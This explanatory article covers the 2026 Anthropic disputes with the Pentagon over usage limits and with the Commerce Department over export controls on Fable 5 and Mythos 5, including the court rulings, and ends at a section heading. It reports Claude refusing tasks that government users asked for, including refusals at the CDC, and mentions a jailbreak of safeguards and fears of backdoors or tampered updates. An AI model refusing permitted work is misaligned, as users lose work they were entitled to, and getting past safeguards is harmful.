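# Setting AI Safety Limits by Public Dispute Between Labs and Governments

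## What is a safety limit set by public dispute?

A safety limit set by public dispute is a restriction on who may use an AI model, or for what, that comes out of an open fight between AI companies and a government. The companies that build the most capable models have to decide who may use each one and for what. Governments want a say too, partly because they are large customers and partly because they are responsible for national security. For many dangerous products, a rule written beforehand settles such questions. In the United States in 2026, several questions about AI had no rule that both sides accepted, and companies and the federal government fought over them publicly, with ultimatums, bans, lawsuits and social media posts.

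Most of the story is two fights between the US government and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In February the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War) demanded that Anthropic drop its last two restrictions on military use of Claude, and Anthropic refused. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models away from foreign nationals, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), published by the London policy institute Chatham House, observed after the February fight that contract negotiators, not legislatures or international bodies, were now making the most consequential decisions about how AI may be used.

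### The terms

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A deployment limit is any restriction on who may use a model, what they may use it for, or when the lab may release it. A minimum age for chatbot users is one example.

A usage limit is a deployment limit on what a customer may do with a model, and labs usually write it into a contract or usage policy. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine could kill without human oversight. The US District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of the resulting lawsuits, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls these terms "a purely contractual limit".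 Anthropic cannot see what the military types into Claude and has no technical means of enforcing the terms.

A release limit governs when or to whom a lab makes a model available. Labs often set these limits themselves. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's two June models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, share one underlying system. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners doing defensive cybersecurity.

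The last term, "prior standard", means a public, general rule, set before the dispute, that specifies what is allowed and who decides. Anthropic had met one a year earlier, in June 2025, when the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, cleared Claude for sensitive unclassified work under FedRAMP. FedRAMP is a standing programme that checks cloud services against published security requirements. Those requirements were older than Claude and also applied to its competitors, and nobody had to make threats to get the clearance done.

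### Applying a standard and fighting over one

A company can learn a safety limit before it acts if the rule-maker has already set a standard, but in a dispute it learns the limit when the government objects to what it has already done. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had by then helped it spend thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. The Commerce Department's letter arrived three days after the release. The Pentagon signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 with Anthropic's restrictions in place, then asked Anthropic to remove them that fall.

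A standard also specifies what counts as a breach. The statute that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth cited against Anthropic, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines a "supply chain risk" as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's justification, raised technical fears that fit this definition, such as hidden backdoors. But he said the risk had grown because of Anthropic's conduct in the negotiations, including its insistence on terms stricter than the law and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Judges have since disagreed on whether a contract dispute can amount to a supply chain risk.

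In June the two sides had even less to go on. The dispute began with a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and Anthropic wrote afterwards that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on one. Anthropic had an interest in saying so because it considered this jailbreak minor, but the government had only just begun to write its own standard. The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to determine which models had cyber capabilities serious enough to need special handling, and to design a voluntary scheme for testing them. It also specified that this section did not authorize mandatory licensing. The Commerce letter, which relied on export law instead, came ten days into that period. The planned standard would measure a model's capabilities, so it would not establish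 how serious a jailbreak must be to justify government action.

In a dispute, each side acts on whatever authority it can find, and the courts get involved later. Two courts have ruled on the Pentagon's actions, with opposite results. In August, the California court held the § 3252 designation unlawful. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different statute. The June controls lasted eighteen days, which left little time for a court to act.

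A public dispute usually leaves a thinner record, too. Before using § 3252, the secretary must consult procurement officials, state in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that a four-page memorandum contained the government's entire rationale, that Michael had completed it after two of the three actions it was meant to justify, and that the file did not discuss milder measures. The Commerce letter was private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce regularly sends "is-informed" letters, which tell a single company that it now needs an export license, and that the government does not publish them.

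Yet a quiet agreement can leave less of a public record than a dispute. In the Pentagon lawsuit, a judge received three months of emails between Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and quoted from them in a public order. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon in the same weeks without a similar dispute. The contract was still unpublished when Brianna Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, discussed it soon afterwards in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. According to Rosen, outsiders had only reports of what the safeguards included.

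In a strategy memorandum of January 9, the Department of War (2026) told its procurement officials to put "any lawful use" language, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The memorandum was general and predated the February ultimatum, so the Pentagon can fairly say that it was applying a rule. But the talks with Anthropic had begun the previous fall, so one party wrote the rule during the negotiation. The memorandum also covers only what officials must ask for, not what should happen to a supplier that declines. Rosen notes that the Pentagon could have ended the contract or reopened the work to competition, and a supplier would have expected one of those responses.

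### Which side wants the stricter limit

Either the lab or the government may want the stricter limit. Anthropic and the same administration had two disputes less than four months apart, and each side wanted the stricter limit in one of them. In the Pentagon case it was Anthropic, which held that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance. Hegseth wanted no limits beyond the law itself. In the June release case it was the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, while Anthropic thought its safeguards were good enough to keep Fable 5 on sale.

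The sorting is based on the question in dispute and tells us little about anyone's general attitude to safety. Fable 5 already had safeguards so broad that, according to Anthropic, many users complained about them, but Commerce wanted something stricter. Sometimes there is no visible disagreement. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that in late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers after the government asked it to.

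This matters for judging the disputes because it tests whether people apply their principles consistently. Someone who sided with Anthropic in February because developers know best what their models can safely do has to either side with Anthropic again in June or explain why the same argument fails. Someone who thinks an elected government must have the final say has to accept its decision whether it adds a safeguard or removes one.

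The consequences of a deadlock also depend on who sets the limit. A lab's usage limit covers only the lab's own model, so a customer who dislikes it can go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did when it signed with OpenAI. The customer loses a supplier if the lab was too cautious, but even a justified limit does nothing to restrict other labs' models. A government's release limit can take a product away from everyone at once, so far more people lose something if the limit is a mistake, and it protects far more people if it is correct.

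The two sides were closer on the underlying principle than their language suggests. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, but Amodei had written the day before that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. In June Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as long as it used a transparent process set out in statute. It objected to how Commerce had used that power and to the evidence.

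### What each side can use

The government has the longer list, and most of what is on it takes effect at once.

- Contracts. The Pentagon is the federal government's biggest buyer of technology, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* argued that its terms can become de facto rules well outside the military.
- Exclusion from procurement. A supply chain risk designation shuts a supplier out of government systems on national security grounds. Past targets were firms with links to adversaries, such as China's Huawei. The damage can spread well beyond those systems: Axios reported that at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel contracts with Anthropic, by its lawyer's count.
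- Export controls. The law firm behind Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) considers the June letter the first case in which Commerce treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Commerce also treated remote access to the model as an export, although three of its own advisory opinions had pointed the other way.
- Investigations. Agencies can demand documents or bring charges under general laws. President Trump held out "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic proved unhelpful while agencies phased Claude out.
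- Public threats. Hegseth warned that he might declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or, alternatively, invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Informal pressure that stops short of a formal order is known as jawboning, and the request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 was a much gentler example of it.

Labs have fewer tools, and these mostly work by imposing delay or cost.

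- Refusal. This is worth as much as the lab is hard to replace. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and, in the same meeting, told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.
- Withdrawal of a product. Anthropic said that it switched off both June models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. It presented this as compliance, and there is no need to read it as a protest. All the same, every customer of the two models felt the effect of a private letter the same day.
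- Litigation. The California judgment came six months to the day after the ban it struck down. Customers can sue as well: Mayer Brown mentions a Fable 5 user with employees in Canada who challenged the Commerce letter.
- Appeal to the public. Amodei published essays, gave interviews and announced the refusal in an open statement. This can backfire, since Michael counted the publicity as part of the risk. The California court held that punishing Anthropic for it violated the First Amendment, while the appeals court in Washington rejected the company's free speech claim.

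### The rules that existed in January 2026

Several sets of rules already applied to frontier models when the year began, and each left open something that the disputes turned on.

- The labs' own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, call for stronger safeguards as models grow more dangerous, but each company writes its own and can change it.
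- California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such frameworks and report serious safety incidents, but it sets no level of danger at which a model must stay off the market.
- The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.
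- Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing of lethal autonomous weapons before deployment, but Rosen points out that it is internal policy and not statute, and that AI which only helps to choose targets falls below its threshold.

### The events of 2026 in order

- January 9: Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into all Pentagon contracts for AI services.
- February 24: Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause.
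- February 26: Amodei publicly refused.
- February 27: Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation.
- March 4: Anthropic received the formal notice.
- March 9: Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.
- March 26: Judge Rita Lin gave Anthropic an early win in California, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) noted.
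- April 8: The appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation before it.
- June 2: Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, less than two weeks after postponing a similar one, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).
- June 9: Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- June 12: Commerce imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic disabled them worldwide.
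- June 26: Commerce let selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again.
- June 30: Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5, which returned to customers the next day.
- August 27: Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.
- September 25: The appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation.
- October 13: Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, a request still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree.

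## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

The lawsuits make this dispute unusually easy to follow. The government filed the documents behind its decision on a public docket, Anthropic added sworn statements, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California used these records to write a chronology that the two sides barely contest.

### From the contract to the deadline

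American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, which it accessed through Anthropic's partner companies. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company the two-year, $200 million agreement. Anthropic's usage policy contained the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare throughout. The Pentagon's own file does not mention Anthropic as a supply chain risk until 2026.

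The dispute started in fall 2025, when the two sides began to discuss expanding Claude's use to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it would have to drop every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

From December 4, Michael, who handled the talks for the Pentagon, and Amodei argued the point by email and traded draft contract language. Amodei had already raised unreliable weapons and outdated surveillance law, and he now added that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Any supplier might give warnings about what its product could do, but the point about surveillance law is an opinion about what the law should cover. The Pentagon had a fair complaint there, since a supplier was asking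 it to accept a policy that Congress had not passed. Amodei presented the limits as technical. He wrote on January 15 that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and not from "second-guessing" the military, and he offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth's January 9 order to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts appeared under the subheading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The order probably left Michael less room to bargain, because any exception for Anthropic would have been an exception to a department-wide policy.

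Both sides also spoke publicly. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on February 12. News reports quoted Hegseth saying that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." In their emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the "noise."

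On February 24 Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth. According to Heck's account, which the government has not disputed, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest that its models were unsafe or compromised. At the end of the meeting he gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. that Friday to accept the clause. He said the designation he was threatening would come immediately and would cut Anthropic off from the Pentagon, everyone affiliated with it, and every other agency. As an alternative, he threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

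Amodei answered publicly on February 26. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested, because AI can undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases and some uses are beyond what the technology can do safely. He added that the company had never objected to any particular military operation.

### The announcements and the paperwork

President Trump posted his order to all federal agencies at 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, 73 minutes before the deadline. He gave the Pentagon and others already using Claude six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to make the designation and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Read literally, this meant a company that sold boots to the Army could no longer pay for a Claude subscription.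 Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this ban, but they would not agree to an injunction against it.

Agencies complied within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its platform for federal staff, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. State Department staff received an internal message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". That Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude.

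Michael finished his memorandum justifying the decision the following week, on Monday, March 2. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. Hegseth used two statutes, and Anthropic did not receive the determination made under the second until March 19, according to its brief to the appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026).

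On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei again. He wrote that he had gone over Anthropic's latest draft with the department's lawyers, and added, "I think we are very close here." He appears to have attached new contract language, and he said he was running out of time. Two days earlier he had described Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat". No agreement followed, and on March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told all its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

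Government lawyers and Judge Lin, in the California case, drew opposite conclusions from that email. The lawyers argued that the Pentagon was unlikely to have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish Anthropic for its public statements. Judge Lin thought it equally unlikely that officials who really feared sabotage would have done so. The email fits at least as well with a third explanation, that the designation was leverage and Michael expected it to produce a signed agreement. That would also explain the ultimatum, but it would not help the government much in court, because both statutes require the measure to be necessary to reduce a supply chain risk.

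### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break. In a message to his staff, which the news site The Information later published, Amodei called the agreement's "safety layer" "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. He had just lost the customer to a competitor, so his message is weak evidence of what the contract does. But OpenAI also had critics who weren't its competitors, and the parties amended the wording after public criticism. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the litigation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

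If a contract allows all lawful uses, the limit is the law, and the Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to decide what the law permits. The same is true if the contract also lists safeguards but defines them by existing law and policy. An amendment can make such a safeguard more specific and still leave the Pentagon to interpret it first. The safeguard also loosens whenever the underlying policy does.

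Anthropic's two limits were different, since a use could be legal and still breach them. But the two sides had not agreed on who would interpret those limits. It is not obvious when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, and Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, so in practice the Pentagon would have judged its own compliance. Anthropic apparently tried to offer some flexibility. According to Michael, its leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception. Michael took this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. Even if Anthropic meant it as flexibility, a commander would understandably not want to call a supplier during a mission.

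### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes at about the same time. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, traces the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, to an incident in which a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified Pentagon networks. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and federal agencies generally can use it. The statutes define "supply chain risk" in similar terms, but a few differences in wording mattered a great deal.

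| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information technology products and the data on them |
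| Notice to the supplier | The statute relies on internal checks and notice to Congress | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless the need is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation unlawful (August 27) | Designation upheld (September 25) |

Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the two statutes have different rules on court review, as the bottom rows show. Congress allowed only the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit) to hear challenges under § 4713. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged that designation before a trial judge in California. Section 3252 does restrict court review where the government limits disclosure of its decision, but Lawfare argued in a separate analysis that Anthropic had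 several ways around the restriction, and Lin went on to decide the case.

The California case was also much broader. It covered Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the company's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. The two results therefore conflict less than they appear to. A judge could find that the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems but that the president may not punish Anthropic by ordering the housing finance agency to do the same.

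### The Pentagon's argument about dependence

The government's lawyers eventually stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could access a model after it was deployed, but the Pentagon still has a serious argument without that claim.

An army has to know that its equipment will work on command, but Anthropic trains values into Claude that no contract can switch off. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, available at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, that Anthropic disables certain tasks, such as making biological weapons, and then trains Claude on a written "constitution" meant to give it a character and principles. Claude could therefore refuse a task at a bad moment without malice or even a decision by anyone at Anthropic. Katsas noted that such restrictions had already stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked.

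Testing has limits because testers can check only the situations they think of. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas saying at the hearing in May that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and his colleague Neomi Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box". If the customer cannot fully inspect the product, it has to rely on the supplier's intentions. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A company that objects to some lawful operations on those grounds could in good faith train its next model to reflect its values, without doing anything its own staff would call sabotage.

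Ending the $200 million contract would not have removed the dependence either, because other defence contractors had built Claude into their own products. The government argued that its ordinary purchasing powers were inadequate for dealing with Anthropic as a subcontractor. The United States was also at war. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the D.C. Circuit's April refusal to suspend the designation "a resounding victory for military readiness".

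Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of something mission-critical creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Many of Anthropic's supporters could accept the principle in these terms. Thayer is a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit.

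This is a good argument for buying from someone else but a weaker one for singling out Anthropic, because the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Claude's best-documented refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon tests each new one before approving it. If opaque, value-laden models endanger military operations, the answer would seem to be a requirement that applies to every supplier.

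The argument also suggests that the government could consistently threaten to use the Defense Production Act while calling the company a danger. Lin thought it absurd to call a company essential to national security and a danger to it in the same week, but a supplier can be dangerous because the customer cannot do without it. The two threats would be inconsistent if the worry were sabotage, since forcing a company to work against its principles would give it more reason to tamper with the product. Dependence was the more convincing worry, but the statutes concern sabotage and similar acts.

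### The August judgment

Parloff, who followed the July hearing for Lawfare, reported that both sides agreed Lin could decide the California case on the written record. Lin ruled for Anthropic on its retaliation, due process and statutory claims.

In a First Amendment retaliation claim, the company must first show that its protected speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government must then prove that it would have acted the same way without that motive. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found evidence of the motive in officials' own statements. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". Michael's complaint about the press was further evidence.

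The government replied that Anthropic would have received the same designation if it had refused silently. Lin rejected this for two reasons. First, the government's lawyers had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, and if so, signing it would not have removed the risk. Second, the restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone at the Pentagon objecting. The first reason is clever but not conclusive, because a refusal can be evidence that a supplier is unreliable even if a signature would not have proved it reliable. The second is stronger, although it doesn't account for the Pentagon's change of policy in January.

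The due process ruling was simpler. The government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first telling the company why or letting it respond. Lin thought a response would have made a difference, since the main fear in Michael's memorandum rested on a misunderstanding of how Claude works that Anthropic could have cleared up. She also saw no emergency that justified acting first.

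Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms," so a supplier's stubbornness does not make it an adversary of the United States. The procedure was also flawed. Pentagon regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment himself while negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth's six letters to congressional committees were identical and, like the rest of the file, lacked the discussion of milder measures that the statute requires.

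The government's explanation had also changed during the litigation. On March 17, Michael swore in a declaration that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk of tampered updates.

Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she found that several agencies had taken no final action that she could set aside. She also repeated that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier, but she struck down the punishment added to that choice. Anthropic estimated that the punishment would have cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

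### The September ruling

Four weeks later Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the § 4713 designation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), she concluded that the statute did not authorize the Pentagon's action, so she did not need to decide the free speech question. Her view was unsurprising after the May hearing, where, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), she told Anthropic's lawyer that "for the life of me" she could find no evidence of the malice that Michael alleged.

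The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion in the restrictions trained into Claude, the refusals government users had encountered, and a recent disagreement over an overseas military operation. Katsas wrote that this disagreement was about whether Anthropic's terms barred Claude's use in the operation, and that it left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. In Lin's account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had only made a comment to a software vendor, nobody at Anthropic tried to stop anything, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Michael himself had written that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use. It is therefore hard to see what was uncertain about the contract, though an official could still have wondered how Anthropic would react the next time.

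The wording of § 4713 helped the Pentagon. The statute does not use the word "adversary", on which Lin had relied, and its phrase "otherwise manipulate" is easier to read as covering a supplier that shapes its product's behaviour than "otherwise subvert". The main legal question left is whether Congress meant the phrase to cover such a supplier. Lawyers often interpret a catch-all phrase by looking at the words before it, which here include "sabotage" and "maliciously". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

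The two courts came closest to direct conflict on free speech. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. He pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a $200 million contract. The Pentagon didn't retaliate after Amodei's January essay either. It acted only when the negotiations failed, and Hegseth's post, despite its insults, was about Anthropic's refusal to accept "all lawful uses".

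Timing cannot settle this, because Amodei's statement of February 26 both refused the contract and publicly criticized the government. Hegseth had threatened the designation two days earlier, and he demanded that Anthropic sign, not that it stay silent, which supports Katsas. But a failed negotiation does not explain why Michael counted bad press as a security risk, or why Hegseth tried to stop companies from dealing with Anthropic on non-military matters. Perhaps the refusal caused the exclusion from Pentagon work, while anger at Anthropic's publicity helped make the rest of the response so broad. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion.

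The judges also disagreed about urgency. Section 4713 lets an agency give notice afterwards if national security requires immediate action, and the majority held that the Pentagon had told Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to object. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic had pointed out in its request to suspend the designation that the Pentagon wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. That arrangement is hard to reconcile with a threat too urgent for advance notice, although a military at war may not be able to replace a risky tool immediately.

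### Where things stand in December 2026

In late November, the D.C. Circuit had still not decided on Anthropic's request for a rehearing by all its active judges. Morse was optimistic about the request because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

On April 2, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the federal appeals court for the western states. It did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction, and the two sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, which it did in September. By then Lin had replaced the temporary order with a final judgment and refused to delay its effect by even a week.

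Lin's judgment removed the bans on civilian agencies using Anthropic's products and on contractors' private dealings with the company. The § 4713 exclusion, in force since March, still applies to Pentagon work for now. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it, after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing in wartime.

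Contractors have to work out how much of their own business that exclusion covers. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. If many do stop, the lawful exclusion will have some of the effect of the unlawful boycott. CCIA, a technology industry association whose members also sell to the government, had supported Anthropic in the case. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) complained that the ruling widens the conduct that can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

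Relations with the rest of the government recovered quickly, at least for a while. Anthropic briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before offering it to partners for defensive cybersecurity in April. On April 17 Amodei had talks at the White House that Anthropic described as "productive and constructive". According to news reports from about that time, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, started using Mythos about six weeks after Hegseth had called his decision final. The US District Court for the Northern District of California cited those reports.

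## What happened when the US government restricted new models?

Mythos, the model that helped repair Anthropic's relations with Washington in April, also led to the company's next dispute there. It could find software vulnerabilities that nobody had noticed, some of them in open-source code that experts had studied for decades, and could combine several into a working attack by itself. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. Under its Project Glasswing programme, the company gave Mythos to 12 American technology and financial firms so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. It then added about 40 American software companies after consulting US security agencies.

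Foreign governments and businesses wanted Mythos too. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a reconstruction for Fortune, reports that Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, and that officials approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post, one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 went on sale. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications customer when the government asked. If the Post is right, the June jailbreak gave officials grounds for export controls that some of them already wanted.

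### The June executive order

The president's June 2 order, Executive Order 14409, was supposed to make this sort of cooperation routine. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a scrapped draft would have invited labs to hand over new models 90 days before launch. The industry reportedly worried that this was too long, and the signed version allows up to 30 days.

Under Section 3 of the White House text, agencies build a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A lab can ask the government whether a model in development meets that threshold. If it does, the lab may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the lab and the government choose together.

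The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage can last.

The order's disclaimer about mandatory licensing is also narrower than it sounds, because it only denies agencies a new power. Another clause preserves every power they already have by law, and under a third, the order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. So the Commerce Department didn't breach the order when it used export law ten days later, even if the word "voluntary" had led labs to expect otherwise.

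### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had told the government several times that Fable 5 would launch on June 9, and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, were testing Fable 5 when they found a way around some of its safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the workaround to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every lab's frontier models.

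Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Their role is hard to judge without names, because a bank worried about its own systems would have had different reasons to call than a competitor of Anthropic's. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. He told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Officials heard from Amazon on Thursday and Lutnick sent the letter on Friday, so any evaluation of the jailbreak itself must have been quick, although the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

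The two sides give different accounts of that Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1:00 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

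Nobody could have expected a proper fix in 90 minutes, so the demand amounted to a pause. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls "would have never happened" if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access, and complained that the company had been overconfident. Anthropic thought the finding was far too minor to justify withdrawing a product. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10:00 p.m.

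### How a letter to one company became a worldwide shutdown

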